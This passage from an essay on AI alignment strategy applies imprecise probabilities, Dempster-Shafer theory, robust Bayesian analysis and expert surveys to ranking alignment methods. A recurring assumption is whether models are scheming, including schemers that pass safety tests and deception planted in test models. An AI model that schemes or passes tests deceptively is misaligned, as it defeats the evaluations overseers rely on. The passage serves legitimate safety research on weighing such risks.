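A member with 90,000 imaginary heads and 10,000 imaginary tails starts at 90%. After a thousand real flips with 500 heads, which is strong evidence that the coin is nearly fair, this member is still at 89.6%. Vallinder shows that for every probability inside the starting range, some member will be at that probability after the flips, so the range never narrows.

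The same thing can happen with N when people disagree about what a test means. Take a range of 5% to 80% for scheming, and let the chance that a schemer passes a test be anything from 30% to 100%. As before, a model that isn't scheming always passes. After one clean test, the lower value falls to 1.6%. The upper value stays at 80% after any number of clean tests, because a pass is no evidence if schemers always pass.

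Narrowing such a range requires excluding some committee members. For the coin, one could exclude members whose imaginary flips add up to more than 100. A thousand real flips with 500 heads would then leave a range of about 45% to 55%. With a limit of a million imaginary flips, the same real flips would hardly narrow the range. The evidence doesn't determine which limit is right.

Brian Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, suggests dropping members who gave the evidence a very low probability. This would work for some evidence about N. Say the chance of finding a hidden plan in a model's internal activity is 38% if the model is scheming and 2% if it isn't, which is again a likelihood ratio of 19. If researchers find such a plan and drop everyone who gave this less than a 10% chance, a range of 0% to 100% becomes 84% to 100%. With a cut-off of 5%, it becomes 63% to 100%, and with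 a cut-off of 1% it stays at 0% to 100%. Vallinder objects that a cut-off also goes beyond the evidence, and that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Hill's method also wouldn't help with the clean test, because every member gave a pass at least a 30% chance.

### Belief and Plausibility

In May 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), that recommends another alternative to single probabilities. It starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one side in six definitely has a star, so your *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6.

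These terms come from a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Lohn summarises an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that something will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Belief is the first number. Plausibility is the first plus the third, or everything that the evidence against leaves open. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two alone:

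$$\text{probability} = \frac{\text{certainty for}}{\text{certainty for} + \text{certainty against}}$$

Experts with very different views can therefore give the same probability. An expert at (0.25, 0.75, 0) and an expert at (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) both give 25%, but the first claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing. The middle votes in CaML's survey were ambiguous in the same way. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

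Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, whose median probabilities at the start were 0.1% and 25%. Despite this 250-fold difference, the two groups could have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
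| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

If these were their views, the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about the case against it and how much is unknown. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and it is hard to believe, because the concerned group would have to think it lacked 99.8% of the relevant knowledge even though its members had specific arguments for expecting catastrophe. Lohn accepts that the groups' stated reasons suggest different levels of Belief.

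The distinction is more useful for the dispute about scheming, where Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% also differ by a factor of 250. If Belrose and Pope's reply to the counting argument is right, Belief in scheming should fall, but its Plausibility should not change, because the reply is not evidence against scheming. Asking Belrose and Pope for both numbers would show how much of their estimate rests on that reply and how much on a separate argument that training produces models that don't scheme.

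The formula for probability is harder to defend. It is undefined for someone who is completely ignorant, because it divides zero by zero. Lohn also notes that it treats ignorance as an even prior. It always gives the credence of someone who started at 50% and used the ratio of the first two numbers as a likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1 to 3, that person ends at 25%, while someone who started at 5% would end at 1.7%.

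### Combining two experts

Lohn's framework also has rules for combining experts' beliefs, which give very different answers. Suppose one expert puts 15% of their belief on catastrophe and 85% on no catastrophe, while another puts 20% and 80%. The rules first multiply these figures, which gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is the conflict between the two experts.

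Dempster's rule discards the 0.29 of conflict and scales the remaining 0.71 up to 1, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042 because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. The table adds Lohn's other cases.

| The experts' remaining certainty | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
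|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| All against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| All against, but the analyst gives each expert a reliability of only 30% | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure. This makes sense only if both started from 50% and each then found separate evidence against catastrophe. If they had both started from 10%, their 15% and 20% would mean that each had found evidence *for* catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give 28%. So whether a developer should be more or less worried than two experts who roughly agree depends on the prior in the formula.

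The two rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is rarely true of people who read the same papers about AI. If ten experts each gave 20% and assigned nothing to ignorance, Dempster's rule would produce a combined probability of about one in a million. For experts who have judged the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead, which multiplies their numbers and takes a root, much like the geometric mean of odds. This method gives a Belief of 0.052, between the two experts' figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

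Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on cases where the results are paradoxical. A similar case arises for N if one expert is 99% certain that a model is aligned, another is 99% certain that it is misaligned without scheming, and each gives the remaining 1% to scheming. Dempster's rule then makes scheming 100% certain, because it is the only possibility that both experts allow. Yager's rule gives scheming a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns almost everything else to ignorance, which is a more sensible description of two experts who contradict each other.

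Lohn's two extra questions seem worth asking even if nobody uses the arithmetic. The answers would still be guesses, as Lohn says, and experts have less practice giving them than giving probabilities.

### Ranges with a confidence attached

A single range forces an assessor to choose between a narrow one that may be wrong and a wide one that says little. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends an approach in which people's confidence in their beliefs plays a part of its own. The assessor gives several ranges, one inside another, and has more confidence in the wider ones. For scheming, with invented numbers, the result might look like this:

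| Confidence | Probability of scheming | RLHF's score (its rival scores 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% to 30% | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Medium | 5% to 50% | 0.30 to 0.57 |
| High | 1% to 80% | 0.12 to 0.59 |

This assessor thinks the rival is better than RLHF, but has low confidence in this judgment. A single credence of 25% would have ranked the rival first without showing that low confidence, and a range of 1% to 80% alone would not have shown which way the assessor leans.

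Confidence can also make inertia less damaging. After 500 heads in a thousand flips, an assessor's widest range for the probability of heads might still be 0% to 100%, but the assessor would be much more confident that the probability is between 48% and 52%. Vallinder considers such ideas promising, though their details need a lot more work.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reports likelihood and confidence separately. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the IPCC's 2021 statements about how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate was 3°C. The IPCC called it likely (a probability of at least 66%), with high confidence, that the warming would be between 2.5°C and 4°C, and very likely (at least 90%), but with only medium confidence, that it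 would be below 5°C. The claim with the higher probability has the lower confidence, which a single number could not have shown.

Hill sees this separation as useful in practice because scientists can report ranges and their confidence in them, while policymakers decide how much confidence a decision needs based on their values. A developer and a regulator might accept the same table for scheming but use different rows because they require different levels of confidence.

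One person's "medium confidence" may be another's "low". Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, proposes a common scale that ties confidence to the weight of the evidence. Such a scale should be easier to apply in climate science, where researchers have measurements, records of past climates and well-tested physics. To apply it to N, two assessors would first have to agree whether clean tests of current models have any weight as evidence about much more capable ones.

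### Who chooses the range?

Ranges are meant to keep people from going beyond their evidence, so it matters how people choose the range. Vallinder considers the most demanding answer, that people should include every probability function their evidence doesn't rule out. He argues that almost every statement would then get a range of 0% to 100%, unless the evidence proved it true or false, and that no amount of ordinary evidence would change this. To avoid this, people have to leave some functions out for reasons other than evidence. Vallinder concludes that the choice of a starting set is probably largely subjective, which gives ranges much less of an advantage over single numbers.

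For N, the choice of range can decide a ranking. Suppose RLHF's rival scores 0.58 instead of 0.50. If the range for scheming is 5% to 80%, RLHF scores at most 0.57, so the rival ranks higher throughout. If the range also includes Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, RLHF scores up to 0.60, and the order is unclear. Whether the rival clearly ranks higher therefore depends on whether the person setting the range considers Belrose and Pope's view reasonable. Someone who expects capable agents to seek power might exclude it as wishful thinking, while someone who sees language models as imitators might exclude the pessimist's 80%.

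A person's worldview influences a range less than it influences a single number. Two people who would never agree on one credence might both accept a range that contains both of theirs, and they can argue about one end of it at a time. Vallinder similarly argues for ranges because any view that allows learning has to go beyond the evidence, but a range lets people go less far beyond it. However, a range wide enough for everyone may be too wide to rank anything.

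The ends of a range are also exact numbers. If evidence can't show that scheming has a probability of 25% rather than 26%, it can't show that the range should start at 5% rather than 6%. One could give each end its own range, but those ranges would have exact ends too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, just as a model of the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. When the purpose is to rank methods, this is a fair answer as long as moving an end by a percentage point wouldn't change the order.

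The choice would be hard to check afterwards, even if everyone eventually learned the truth about N. Scoring rules for single probabilities, such as the Brier score, give forecasters their best expected result when they report exactly what they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no rule that gives a range a single numerical score can do the same. Forecasting sites therefore can't reward honest ranges as they reward honest probabilities, and a developer would have trouble telling whether an assessor chose 5% to 80% with care or just to be safe.

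## Which rankings hold whatever reasonable prior is used?

Some rankings don't depend on how an assessor chose a range. A ranking of methods is stable over a stated set of priors if it stays the same under every prior in the set. The most demanding set contains every coherent prior, including ones that nobody holds. If a ranking is stable over that set, a worldview can affect it only through the choice and wording of the assumptions.

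### A ranking that needs no agreed prior

If all of method X's assumptions are also on method Y's list, X's assumptions are at least as likely to hold as Y's. Suppose X uses interpretability tools only to flag suspicious models for people to investigate. It needs I but not N, since catching schemers is the point of it. Y is representation engineering, which needs both. Then

$$P(N \wedge I) = P(I) \times P(N \mid I) \le P(I)$$

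because a conditional probability is never above 1. With longer lists, Y's score is X's score multiplied by the probability of Y's extra assumptions given X's, so the same argument works.

The proof uses only the rules of probability, so the optimist who puts scheming at 5% and the pessimist who puts it at 80% must both accept the ranking. New evidence can't overturn the ranking, even if they disagree about the evidence's likelihood ratio, because their credences will still be coherent after they update. The ranking also holds if we pool the experts' probabilities for each assumption separately and then multiply the results, the procedure that could reverse other rankings the experts shared.

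It is enough for Y's assumptions together to imply X's, even if the lists don't match item by item. For example, the assumption that tools will detect planted deception at least nine times out of ten by 2030 implies that they will detect it at least five times out of ten by then. A method that needs only the weaker tools therefore ranks at least as high as an otherwise identical method that needs the stronger ones.

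The result depends on both lists using terms in the same sense. Suppose X needs only "the model is not scheming", in the wide sense of *Training Natural Schemers*, which counts secret corner-cutting as scheming. Y needs both I and the same statement in Carlsmith's narrower sense. X's list is then not part of Y's, although the shared wording makes it look that way. Someone who expects corner-cutting to be common might give the wide version 0.4, the narrow version 0.75, and I a credence of 0.7 given the narrow version. X then scores 0.4 and Y scores 0.53.

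A list can also be short because its author stopped early, as Dung and Mai may have done by leaving scheming off debate's list.

Even with perfect lists of assumptions, the result compares only how likely the assumptions are to hold, not how much each plan would achieve. A plan to do nothing has no assumptions, so its empty list is part of every other list and its assumptions hold with probability 1, yet it achieves nothing. Flagging suspicious models may likewise achieve less than representation engineering would if it worked.

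### When neither list implies the other

In most pairs of methods, neither list of assumptions is likely to contain the other. If there were ten possible assumptions, and each method had an independent 50% chance of needing each one, one list would contain the other in only about 11% of pairs.

If X's assumptions don't imply Y's and Y's don't imply X's, some coherent priors favour X and others favour Y. There is a possible situation s in which all of X's assumptions hold and at least one of Y's fails, and a situation t in which all of Y's hold and at least one of X's fails. An assessor who gives s a probability of 0.8 and t a probability of 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over everything else, gives X's assumptions a probability of at least 0.8 of all holding and Y's at most 0.2. Swapping the probabilities of s and t reverses the ranking. Neither prior is dogmatic, since both can give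 some probability to every possibility.

If alignment approaches are ranked by how probable their assumptions are, approach X ranks at least as high as approach Y under every coherent prior only if Y's assumptions imply X's. Any other ranking can hold under every reasonable prior only if some coherent priors are ruled out as unreasonable, and people can disagree about which ones to rule out.

Sometimes they need to exclude very little. RLHF needs N and competent raters (call this R), while representation engineering needs N and I. Neither list contains the other, but N is on both, so

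$$\frac{P(N \wedge R)}{P(N \wedge I)} = \frac{P(N)\,P(R \mid N)}{P(N)\,P(I \mid N)} = \frac{P(R \mid N)}{P(I \mid N)}$$

When two methods both need N, the probability of N cancels out of the comparison. In the first worked example, R had a probability of 0.6 given N, and the assessor's other credences imply about 0.64 for I given N, which is why representation engineering came first. Carlsmith disagrees with Belrose and Pope about scheming by a factor of 250, but they would all rank these two methods the same way if they agreed on which of R and I is more probable when the model is not scheming. Many methods need N, and its probability can change the order of two methods only when one needs N and the other doesn't.

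### Counting the priors

When no ranking holds under every reasonable prior, we can still ask which method ranks higher under most of them. Suppose method X needs only assumption N, to which reasonable people give probabilities from 0.3 to 0.95, and method Y needs only assumption I, to which they give probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. Each pair of probabilities is a point in a box 0.65 wide and 0.6 high, with an area of 0.39. Y ranks higher only where I is more probable than N, which is a triangle with two sides of 0.4 and an area of 0.08. X ranks higher over the remaining 0.31, or about 79% of the box's area.

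Narrowing the ranges can reverse this apparently fairly strong support for X. If further argument convinces everyone that N is between 0.3 and 0.5 and I is between 0.3 and 0.7, the new box has an area of 0.08 and lies entirely inside the original one. X now ranks higher only in a triangle with an area of 0.02, so Y ranks higher over 75% of the new box.

The share can change even if nobody changes the ranges. Weighting all the points equally is itself a choice, and others are just as easy to defend:

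| Priors counted | Share that rank X higher |
|---|---|
| Full ranges, all points equal | 79% |
| Full ranges, all points equal on a scale of log odds | 88% |
| Full ranges, N and I rise together from their lowest values to their highest | 100% |
| Full ranges, I rises as N falls | 68% |
| N from 0.3 to 0.5 and I from 0.3 to 0.7, all points equal | 25% |

The third row shows what we would expect if a single belief about training determined both credences. Someone at the bottom of both ranges gives N 0.3 and I 0.1, and someone at the top gives 0.95 and 0.7. Both rank X higher, as does everyone in between, so people who disagree about everything else could agree about this ranking. Equal weighting instead gives some weight to combinations that few people may hold, such as 0.3 for N and 0.7 for I.

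### Rank acceptability

Researchers who study decisions with several criteria have a name for such a share. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced, decision makers don't have to say how much each criterion matters to them. The analyst instead works out which opinions would make each option the best one. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, developed the method further for groups. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, defines an option's rank acceptability index as the share of parameter values that give it a particular rank. For the box, X's index for first place is

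$$b_X = \iint_{n > i} f(n, i)\, dn\, di$$

where n is the credence in N, i is the credence in I, and f is the weight given to each point. When analysts know nothing about people's preferences, they make f the same everywhere, which gives the 79%. If they learn that a weight must lie in some interval, they spread f evenly over the points that remain, as in the smaller box.

Tervonen used the method to choose between ten groups of lifts for a high-rise building. It reduced them to four serious candidates, one of which was clearly the best compromise. The unknown weights in that case were preferences, and a lift isn't wrong for a building just because another owner would care more about floor space. But credences in N can be badly wrong, however many points in a box agree with them, so the 79% is not the probability that X is the better method.

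The function f is also a prior over priors. Someone who believed that all points in the full box deserved equal weight would have average credences of 0.625 in N and 0.4 in I, and could rank X first from those two numbers alone. In the smaller box the averages are 0.4 and 0.5, and Y ranks first. Tervonen similarly warns that the index can change when the analyst rescales the criteria. Adding a new option can change it too, if the analyst uses the best and worst options to set the scale.

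But if X ranks higher at every point in a box, its index is 100% however anyone weights the points, and the ranking is stable over that box. This is easy to check when the two methods need one assumption each, because X always ranks higher if the lowest reasonable credence in N is above the highest reasonable credence in I.

The method also gives the average opinion among those who favour each option, which seems more useful for alignment than its other output. In the full box, with all points weighted equally, the average supporter of X assigns 0.67 to N and 0.36 to I, while the average supporter of Y assigns 0.43 and 0.57. These averages also depend on f, but a developer can use them to see roughly what someone would have to believe to prefer each method, and then argue about those beliefs instead of counting points.

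### How wrong can a prior be?

Statisticians studied the same problem in the 1980s under the name robust Bayesian analysis. James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Watson and Holmes's *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) traces part of the motivation to Berger's point that nobody can state a prior exactly, especially in limited time. Even de Finetti, a subjectivist, wanted people to check how an answer changes when they slightly alter their initial opinion.

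One common check starts from a single prior π₀ and allows for the possibility that part of it is mistaken. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the set of priors

$$\pi = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q$$

where ε is the share of the prior that might be wrong and q is whatever should replace it. Suppose π₀ gives X a score of x and Y a lower score of y, and neither list implies the other. In the worst case, q gives X's assumptions a probability of 0 and Y's a probability of 1. X still ranks higher if (1 − ε)(x − y) is greater than ε, which means

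$$\varepsilon < \frac{x - y}{1 + x - y}$$

With scores of 0.625 and 0.4, the ranking holds as long as less than about 18% of the prior is wrong. In the earlier comparison, a rival at 0.50 ranked above RLHF at 0.45, and that ranking can fail once about 5% of the prior is wrong. If the lower-ranked method also makes all of the higher-ranked method's assumptions, the order cannot reverse, however much of the prior is wrong.

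This is a better summary than a share of the box because it needs no weighting of priors. A developer could choose one value of ε for a whole ranking, perhaps 10%, and treat any two methods whose scores differ by less than 0.11 as unranked unless one list implies the other. But the choice of ε is a judgement. The worst case may also be too harsh, since there may be nobody who believes a q that makes one method certain to work and the other certain to fail. Statisticians therefore usually restrict q, and Watson and Holmes say the challenge for this approach is choosing the kind and size of the set of priors.

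Evidence can make a ranking hold across a range of priors. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, calculated how high the probability of success on the next trial could be after various numbers of successes and failures. For example, the trials could be an interpretability tool's attempts to detect deception that researchers have planted in test models. Suppose we allow any prior that gives each success rate between half and twice the weight that a flat prior does. Before any trials, the probability that the tool will catch the next deception is between about 0.33 and 0.67. After 10 successes and 10 failures, it is between 0.44 and 0.56. A rival tool known to succeed 60% of the time could not be ranked against this one before the trials, but would clearly rank higher afterwards.

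Tests for scheming don't narrow the range as reliably. Lavine quotes Berger's standard that an answer is good only if it would be about the same for any reasonable prior *and* any reasonable sampling model. A sampling model gives the probability of each result if a given hypothesis is true. People agree on the sampling model for planted deception because each trial is a hit or a miss, but for N they disagree about whether a schemer would pass a test 30% or 90% of the time. To meet Berger's standard, a ranking that depends on a clean test would have to hold for both figures.

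### When people agree on N and I

Suppose everyone agrees that N and I each have a probability of 0.6, but they don't know how the two are related. A method that needs both could then score anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, by the limits used earlier for representation engineering. It could therefore rank above or below a rival that everyone scores at 0.35.

If N and I are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.36, which puts the method just ahead of the rival. But they may not be independent, and the method ranks higher only if the probability of N given I is above 0.35/0.6, or about 58%. That probability could be well above 58% if good tools help developers remove scheming. It could also be lower if developers put enough effort into interpretability to make I true only after they have seen signs of scheming.

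Engineers face this problem when they calculate the chance that several safety systems will fail together. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004), Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues warn against assuming that failures are independent just because nobody has data on how they are related. A fire or flood can disable several components at once, and in practice such common causes often matter more than separate random failures. Ferson and colleagues recommend calculating the lowest and highest possible joint probabilities instead, using limits that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out in 1935. The range between them can be wide even when each assumption is likely to hold. If five assumptions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them hold could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, while assuming independence would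 give 0.59.

A ranking can be settled, however, even when the methods' limits overlap. If one method needs N and I, and another needs N, I and R, where R has a probability of 0.8, the limits are 0.2 to 0.6 for the first and 0 to 0.6 for the second. The first method can never rank lower, because the second needs every assumption that the first does. A developer therefore has to compare the methods under one prior at a time, since looking only at each method's highest and lowest scores will make stable rankings seem uncertain.

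### Fifty-nine leaders and the date of AGI

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of experts for their credences in the assumptions of competing alignment methods. The closest existing rankings come from surveys about priorities, which also reflect views on cost and on how neglected or important a problem is. These rankings can still show how much the order depends on who answers.

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey about where resources should go. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. They rated several areas from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, while work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

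The low average for misaligned AI combines two groups whose views differed according to when they expected AGI. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent thought it had an even chance of existing by 2033. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. If enough of the people at the meeting had expected AGI early, the average would have been positive without any change in either group's opinions.

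This is the box example with people in place of points. But differences in how worried respondents are overall probably don't explain the split, because their AGI dates and their estimates of existential risk were only weakly correlated (−0.25). People who expect AGI later may instead think that there is more time to work on misalignment, or that other dangers will arrive first.

One critic objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos by central members of that camp. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the group was selected this way but thought the memos had less influence, partly because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter named five other camps, including academic machine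 learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The criticism makes the averages hard to generalise. But if invitations favoured people with similar views, the split among them is more striking, and the wider field probably disagrees at least as much. AI researchers in general seem to expect slower progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the middle half of answers for when machines could do all tasks or all jobs ran from about 2045 to after 2120. At the summit, the middle half of dates for AGI, a less demanding milestone, ran from 2031 to 2036.

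The critic also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted more money for every area, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, and a score of −0.14 would mean something different in each case. One respondent rated areas mainly by how neglected they were, so a negative rating need not mean that someone considers misaligned AI unlikely or unimportant.

### A hundred and five research areas

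O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about technical work in much more detail. For *Expert Survey*, they invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did so. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The statement about importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The statement about tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

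The respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. These areas are missing because few specialists answered, not because they scored badly. The other 76 are ranked on between 3 and 16 ratings each. These were the top five:

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
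|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

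Changing one person's rating can change the order at the top. If one of the three people who rated the leading area 5 for importance had rated it 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. If the one person who rated chemical and biological testing 4 for importance had rated it 5, that area would have come first with 21.67.

The gap of 0.03 between second and third place means nothing. With so few ratings, we can work out the smallest spread that would produce each average. Even with that spread, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.7, roughly ninety times the gap. (This treats errors in importance and tractability as independent, and three or four ratings are too few to trust the exact figure.)

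Larger gaps can also be noise. O'Brien and colleagues report the variance of the ratings for the areas with the most and least agreement, which gives a rough idea of how far an area's rank could move. Detecting hidden abilities ranked 6th, with 16 ratings on each scale and the strongest agreement. Moving its score up or down by one standard error, while keeping the other areas' scores fixed, would put it anywhere from 5th to 10th. Feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability that tries to identify the components of a network's computation, ranked 60th, with six or seven ratings that differed widely. The same change would put it anywhere from 40th to 73rd.

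More respondents would reduce this noise, but an area's rank would still depend partly on how generous its own specialists are, because different people rated different areas. Research on making AI systems' decisions explainable came 40th, with averages of 4.00 and 3.43. If its specialists had each been half a point more generous on both scales, it would have scored 17.7 and come 11th. Asking people to rate areas they knew probably made the ratings better informed, but O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

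The rankings also depend on how research is divided into areas. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th, "interpretability foundations" 55th and feature and circuit analysis 60th, so someone who wanted evidence about assumption I could quote whichever suited them. A few decisions about how to present the results also mattered. O'Brien and colleagues say their list of the fifteen most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but the areas in 11th and 12th place fall short on tractability. Applying the rule would replace them with the areas in 16th and 19th place, still giving exactly fifteen.

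The abstract of the conference version of *Expert Survey* calls the result a "data-driven ranking" that could support funding decisions. The full report more cautiously describes the results as directional, which is fair because some comparisons hold up well. Debate averaged 4.10 for importance and 3.50 for tractability. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model replaces the human raters of RLHF, averaged 3.10 and 2.80. Ten people rated each on both scales. Debate is ahead on both, so it would rank higher whether someone multiplied the averages, added them, or cared almost entirely about one.

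When neither area is ahead on both scales, their order can depend on the formula, as the ranking of securing access to AI systems shows. It averaged 4.75 for importance, among the highest in the survey, but only 2.75 for tractability, and it came 44th. Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would move it to 48th, although the top five would stay in the same order. A funder with far more than $10 million might put it near the top. As with the earthquake estimates for nuclear sites, large differences are more likely than small ones to hold when the assessor or method changes, but no choice of formula can reverse the debate comparison, although more ratings could.

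## What can be decided without agreeing on the probabilities?

Most choices between research areas are less clear than the one between debate and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but funders still have to divide their money.

Suppose a funder can back project X, which works only if N is true (the model is not scheming), or project Y, which works only if I is true (interpretability scales to stronger models). In world 1 only N holds, and in world 2 only I holds. The benefits below are in arbitrary units. Splitting the budget produces more than half of the 10 units that come from fully funding the project that works, because the first grants to a project do more good than later ones. Regret is how much more benefit the best choice for that world would have produced.

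| | World 1 | World 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Back Y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Split the money | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If p is the probability of world 1, the expected payoff is 10p for backing X, 10(1 − p) for backing Y, and 7 for splitting the money. So splitting is best whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. A funder who puts p at 0.35 and one who puts it at 0.65 disagree about which project will probably work, but both should split the money.

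This depends on diminishing returns. With constant returns, the split has a payoff of 5, and at least one of X and Y always has an expected payoff of 5 or more, so the split never has a higher expected payoff than both. A cautious funder might still choose it because its worst-case regret is 5, compared with 10 for X or Y. But unless p is exactly 0.5, that funder gives up some expected payoff.

### Rules for acting on a set of priors

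If reasonable values of p range from 0.2 to 0.8, no choice in the table is best for all of them. Decision theorists have proposed many rules for this situation, and *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six.

Under the strictest standard, *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another only if its expected payoff is at least as high under each prior in the set. The ranking of the two options is then stable. A method whose assumptions are a subset of another's meets this standard on probability of working, because it is at least as likely to work under every prior. None of the three funding choices meets the standard against both of the others.

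A less demanding standard, which the same paper calls "subjectively rational", compares only each option's lowest expected payoff. This "maxmin" rule comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986). Over the range from 0.2 to 0.8, X and Y can each have an expected payoff as low as 2, while the split always has 7, so a funder who follows the rule splits. The rule also explains the common preference for red over blue in Ellsberg's urn.

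Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if they followed the rule with some set of priors. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who likes two options equally never thinks a mixture of them is worse, which allows them to prefer hedging. But the theorem derives the set of priors from a person's preferences, so it doesn't determine which priors a funder ought to include.

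That matters because the most pessimistic prior can determine the choice by itself. Over the earlier range of 5% to 80% for scheming, RLHF's score falls from 0.57 to 0.12. If a rival scores 0.13 whatever the truth about N, a maxmin developer picks the rival, although RLHF scores higher at every credence in scheming below 78%.

Isaac Levi's rule, from *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, avoids this by permitting any option that has the highest expected payoff under at least one prior in the set. The two rules differ over a badly run split that pays only 4 in both worlds, when the only alternatives are X and Y. A maxmin funder takes the split, because its lowest expected payoff is 4, compared with 2 for X or Y. No funder with a single value of p would take it, since X or Y always has an expected payoff of at least 5, so Levi's rule forbids it. A rule that only compares options two at a time can't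 forbid it, because neither X nor Y beats it under every prior. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, examines this kind of difference.

Levi's rule often permits too many options. With p anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, it permits X, Y and the good split, so it doesn't help a funder choose among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jon Williamson thinks this leads to paralysis, whereas Levi accepted that people "may face choices where there is no best option available to them". The rule can also forbid a sensible compromise. If the set contains only two experts' values, 0.2 and 0.8, the rule forbids the split, because each expert expects more from a favourite project (8) than from the split. The split becomes permissible only if the set also includes mixtures of their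 views, as Levi thought it should.

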